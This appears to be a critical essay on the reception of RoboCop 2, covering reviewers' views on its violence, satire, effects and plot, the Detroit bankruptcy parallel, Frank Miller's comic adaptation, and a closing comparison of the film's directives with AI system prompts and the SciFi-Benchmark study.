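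The film was rated R, so children under 17 needed an adult with them, but shops were selling RoboCop toys. The Christian Science Monitor's *For Violence, 'Robocop 2' Hits a Summer High* pointed this out in August and raised the concern that troubled adolescents would identify with Hob.

The Motion Picture Association of America, which rates films and vets their advertising, had already refused to let the trailer show Hob with a gun. Erickson, who worked on the campaign, found this hypocritical, because two years earlier Orion's trailer for the gang film *Colors* had shown many underage boys firing machine guns. He concluded that the association let advertisements show black and Mexican-American children as killers, but not white children.

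Hob has had defenders too. Moria calls him the film's most adventurous creation, and the Saturn Awards, which honour science fiction, fantasy and horror, nominated Gabriel Damon for the part. Erickson found the sight of Hob bleeding on a heap of money disturbing but illuminating, because in his view the war on drugs has turned children into killers. *The Strange Case Of ROBOCOP 2* (Birth.Movies.Death., 2017) is by a reviewer who was nine when the film came out and watched it several times on video. He identified with Hob, as the Monitor had feared, but he mainly remembered being surprised that Hob could die, because he had thought "my kind was safe".

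### Violence and satire

The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer considered the film sadism masquerading as satire and its jibes at business and advertising hypocritical, but admired the opening minutes. In them, an advertisement promotes a car alarm that electrocutes thieves, and a newsreader reports a nuclear disaster in the rainforest. On the street, a man mugs an old woman, and two prostitutes then rob him. The shop behind them explodes as a gang breaks in to steal guns. The reviewer thought the sequence might have made "the perfect short".

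Ebert liked the same advertisement. Moria prefers the one for Sunblock 5000, a blue-and-green lotion, sold with a cancer warning, for a world without an ozone layer. The hostile reviewers objected to what surrounded the jokes, and few said that the film had no good ones. Ebert described the film as having a split personality, with gruesome scenes that pass as if they meant nothing. Foster on Film, a review site, blames the director, arguing that Kershner, unlike Verhoeven, didn't know how to mix humour with savagery.

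Erickson makes the more practical objection that after the first twenty people die by machine gun, the effects lose their shock value and the violence becomes repetitive. This is a better criticism than the charge of sadism because it doesn't depend on guessing what the film-makers enjoyed. The first film was also extremely violent, but its worst scene, the murder of Murphy, gives Murphy a reason to spend the rest of the story looking for his killers. In RoboCop 2, most of the people who die at the unveiling of the Cain cyborg are strangers to the audience.

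Miller was puzzled by the response. In remarks on RoboCop Archive, he says some people were most appalled by the things he found very funny, though he also thinks the film "kind of veered out of control". Kershner had wanted less emphasis on bloodshed than in the first film and more on what he called "the violence of the soul". After Peter Rainer panned the film in the Los Angeles Times, Kershner published an article in the same paper in July 1990. Its headline described RoboCop as "a Hero for Our Times".

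### Murphy's missing story

Early in the film, RoboCop parks outside the house where his widow, Ellen, lives with their son, and watches them. She sues OCP. The company's lawyers press him to tell her that her husband is dead, and he does when she visits, although she is ready to accept him. She leaves in tears and does not appear again.

Many critics wanted more of this. Deseret News found these scenes poignant and complained that the film then carries on as if they had never happened. Ebert suspected that RoboCop was lying to his programmers when he agreed that he was only a machine, and was annoyed never to find out. Joseph O'Brien, who later co-wrote the television series *RoboCop: Prime Directives*, calls the meeting with Ellen powerful and says that dropping her story is one of the film's major flaws.

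Erickson suggests a simple fix, moving the meeting with Ellen to after the electric shock. RoboCop would then be thinking for himself, and sending her away would be his choice. In the film, he does it under pressure from the company that owns him, and once he is free he doesn't go back to her or explain why not.

Mayo (1990), reviewing the film for the Roanoke Times in *"RoboCop 2" Does Everything That a Good Sequel Should*, saw the conflict between man and machine as central to the story and thought it worked well. Moria's reviewer feels for Murphy most when lawyers debate whether he is property. The film does contain what both reviewers describe, but nearly all of it comes in the first half. Randy Parker, who gave the film two stars out of four in 1990, likewise wrote that it promises to live up to the original "for a while".

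The film also neglects Lewis. Deseret News couldn't always tell if she was still in the story, and Nancy Allen, who played her, felt the character didn't resemble the Lewis of the first film. Some of this was due to the rewriting, because earlier drafts had included more about Lewis's past and Murphy's marriage.

### Too much like the first film

Maslin wrote that the first film was an idea and the sequel an afterthought. Jack Wilkinson of United Press International was milder, calling the sequel a violent, noisy satire like the original, "though not as well done".

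The film's two warmest reviews compared it with *Total Recall*, which Verhoeven had made instead and which was then also in cinemas. Mayo found *RoboCop 2* much more effective and thought it could be the sleeper hit of the summer. Jay Scott, in Toronto's Globe and Mail, also preferred its script and said that Verhoeven's absence went "happily unnoticed". Scott enjoyed the borrowings that bothered other critics, including some from *Frankenstein*, *Metropolis* and a cheap film about Hitler's brain in a bottle. He credited Kershner with a talent for sequels that improve on the original.

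Hardly anyone disputed the quality of the stop-motion, although David Denby of New York magazine called the whole film "surprisingly cheap-looking". Variety, which disliked the film, conceded that it had enough technical dazzle for "hardware fans". Erickson says the only people he has met who like the film are fans of special effects, and that they love it. He also says that in the scenes without the monster, ordinary camera angles often make RoboCop look like a man in a costume.

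The effects did give the sequel something new, despite the charge to the contrary, since the first film had no sequence on the scale of the final battle. The complaint about Murphy largely stands, because he spends that battle trading blows with a machine, much as Weller had warned. Davison later said that people "sure hated" the film and that critics had "murdered" him and Miller. He added that Kershner never directed another picture.

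### What reviewers made of OCP's plans

The 1990 reviews by Deseret News, The Christian Science Monitor and Mayo don't mention the directives, and Ebert's refers only to the earlier reprogramming that makes RoboCop call himself a machine. Ebert thought RoboCop was funny because people laugh at anything that seems intelligent but obeys "laws of behavior it doesn't understand", and he compared RoboCop to wind-up plastic teeth. The theory fits the patrol with Lewis well, but he applied it to the character in general.

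Later reviewers paid more attention to the sequence, mostly as comedy. Moria counts the citizens' committee meetings among the funniest scenes, and Foster on Film finds the result amusing but lists it among the ideas that the script introduces and then drops. Christian Sauvé's *Robocop 2 (1990)* (2017) names the "over-programming interlude" as one of a few moments good enough for a remake to borrow. Erickson thinks the jokes are suitably cynical but too cruel to be very funny, because they take away RoboCop's basic dignity.

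Maxwell Guttman of Fordham University comes closest to treating the list of directives as more than a joke. He takes the long, conflicting list as a symbol of how complicated the science of human behaviour is, but he doesn't ask how anyone should write rules for a machine.

Reviewers in 1990 paid more attention to the choice of Cain, but they saw it as a plot hole. Deseret News noted that the police officers' brains had proved unstable and that Faxx then picked a psychotic criminal, and added, "Say again?" Ebert could see no better reason than the need for a monster at the end. The film does give a reason, which is that Faxx is looking for someone who wants to live forever. It is a bad reason, and critics disagreed about whether the mistake was Faxx's or the screenwriters'. Mayo, who enjoyed Belinda Bauer's performance as Faxx, thought the story moved logically.

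### Later reputation

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the film's themes a simplistic repetition of the first film's, but credits Kershner and Miller with "narrative clarity and dash" and describes their Detroit as a circle of Hell drawn by DC Comics. The praise for clarity is unusual. Ebert had called the screenplay a confusion of unfinished ideas, and Kleinman, in his 2025 article for the film's 35th anniversary, finds the plot overstuffed to the point of incoherence. The basic plot is easy to follow, but the material added to it is confusing, such as the police strike, which hardly affects the ending.

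The Birth.Movies.Death. review finds that the film gets a surprising amount right, including its satire and its willingness to try new things with RoboCop, but concludes that almost none of it works. Frame Rated's *ROBOCOP 2 (1990)* takes a similar view of the politics, describing pointed satire stuck inside the conventions of a *Rambo* sequel. It also contrasts Miller's rebellious heroes with his later description of the Occupy Wall Street protesters as louts, thieves and rapists.

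Other writers have taken more interest in the film's ideas. Craig Johnson, in Socialist Worker in 2014, saw the replacement of RoboCop as planned obsolescence, in which a company makes its own product out of date to sell another. That year, the film scholars David Roche and Isabelle Schmitt-Pitiot compared the scenes in the first two films where Murphy sees his reflection. In the first film, he has a single, damaged face, part flesh and part machine. In the second, he remembers his human face in a bathroom mirror, and a cut replaces it with the helmet, as if they belonged to two different people.

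Cwik, writing for the film magazine Reverse Shot, agrees that the sequel is inferior but finds its mix of old and new effects fascinating. He calls Cain's digital face the boldest leap of its kind up to then, which is generous, since *The Abyss* had shown a computer-generated face made of water a year earlier. He argues more persuasively that the contrast between the effects adds to the story, because the physical puppet used for RoboCop's exposed human face when the gang takes him apart looks more alive than Cain's digital face.

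The film shows little sign of a revival in 2026. Rotten Tomatoes dates several reviews from 1990 to 2026, apparently because it added them this year. Recent viewer comments range from "so incredible" to "a very bad Movie!"

### Detroit goes bankrupt

When Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, journalists remembered that the film had shown the city unable to pay its debts. The New York Post raised the subject again in February 2014, shortly before a remake of the first film opened, in an article on which of the series' predictions had come true.

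The film's bankrupt Detroit resembles the real one fairly loosely. In the film, according to Moria, the city owes OCP $39 million for policing, and the mayor holds a telethon to raise it. The real Detroit owed about $18 billion to pensioners, bondholders and many others, and American law does not let creditors foreclose on a city's property. A bankrupt city was also a plausible prediction in 1989, because New York had come close to bankruptcy in 1975 and Cleveland had defaulted in 1978. The film was more accurate about who would be in charge. By the time Detroit filed for bankruptcy, Michigan's governor had appointed an emergency manager to control the city's finances, overriding its elected leaders.

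Erickson thinks the film looks prescient for a broader reason. He sees OCP's aim of replacing democracy with private ownership as a blueprint for what has since happened to public services in the United States.

### Miller's script as a comic

Between 2003 and 2006, Avatar Press published *Frank Miller's RoboCop*, a nine-part comic that Steven Grant adapted from Miller's screenplay. Miller's admirers could then judge whether the studio had spoiled a better film. Ken Tucker of Entertainment Weekly gave the comic a D and complained of a tired story. A writer for the humour site I-Mockery said that the comic made him want to watch the film again to get rid of the bad taste.

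Kleinman is kinder and suggests that the film and the comic together make one decent story. The comic drops the drug gang and follows RoboCop as he tries to keep order during the police strike. It has more television satire than the film, including an advertisement for a doughnut shop that has become the safest place in town because the striking officers all eat there. But the drawings are so crowded with violence that they are hard to read, and RoboCop keeps breaking down and needing repair. Kleinman finds the comic as incoherent as the film, though more focused.

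He does prefer the comic's ending. In it, RoboCop has retired to an abandoned shed outside Detroit, where he hears crime at night, unplugs his charging cables and drives back into the city. The comic can't show how Miller's script would have worked on screen, but it gives little reason to think the script was a lost masterpiece.

### The film in the AI debate

*RoboCop 2* has played little visible part in discussions of AI. Companies now give chatbots standing instructions called system prompts, and some train their models on written principles that they call a constitution. No prominent writer on AI appears to have compared either to Faxx's directives, though the comparison seems obvious. The film's poor reputation may be one reason. Another may be that writers who want an example of a dangerous machine already have HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

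HAL appears in the most systematic attempt to draw rules for AI from fiction, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025). The paper used a language model to recall the key decisions that machines make in 824 works, most of them science fiction. The model turned each decision into a question, with the machine's original choice and several alternatives as possible answers, and people voted on a sample of them. The fictional machines' choices matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. A present-day model's choices matched 79.4% of the time, rising to 95.8% when it was given a constitution drawn from the stories. The paper's main examples come from *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

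One of the sample constitutions has eight rules, two of which apply to RoboCop's problem. The first is that a machine should ask humans for guidance when its directives conflict, which none of Faxx's readable directives requires. The second is that it should not act on its own logic without seeking outside views, which is close to "Pool opinions before expressing yourself". Sermanet and colleagues found that their constitutions improved the models' answers, but the models were judging written options, with no risk that a gunman would escape while they consulted someone.
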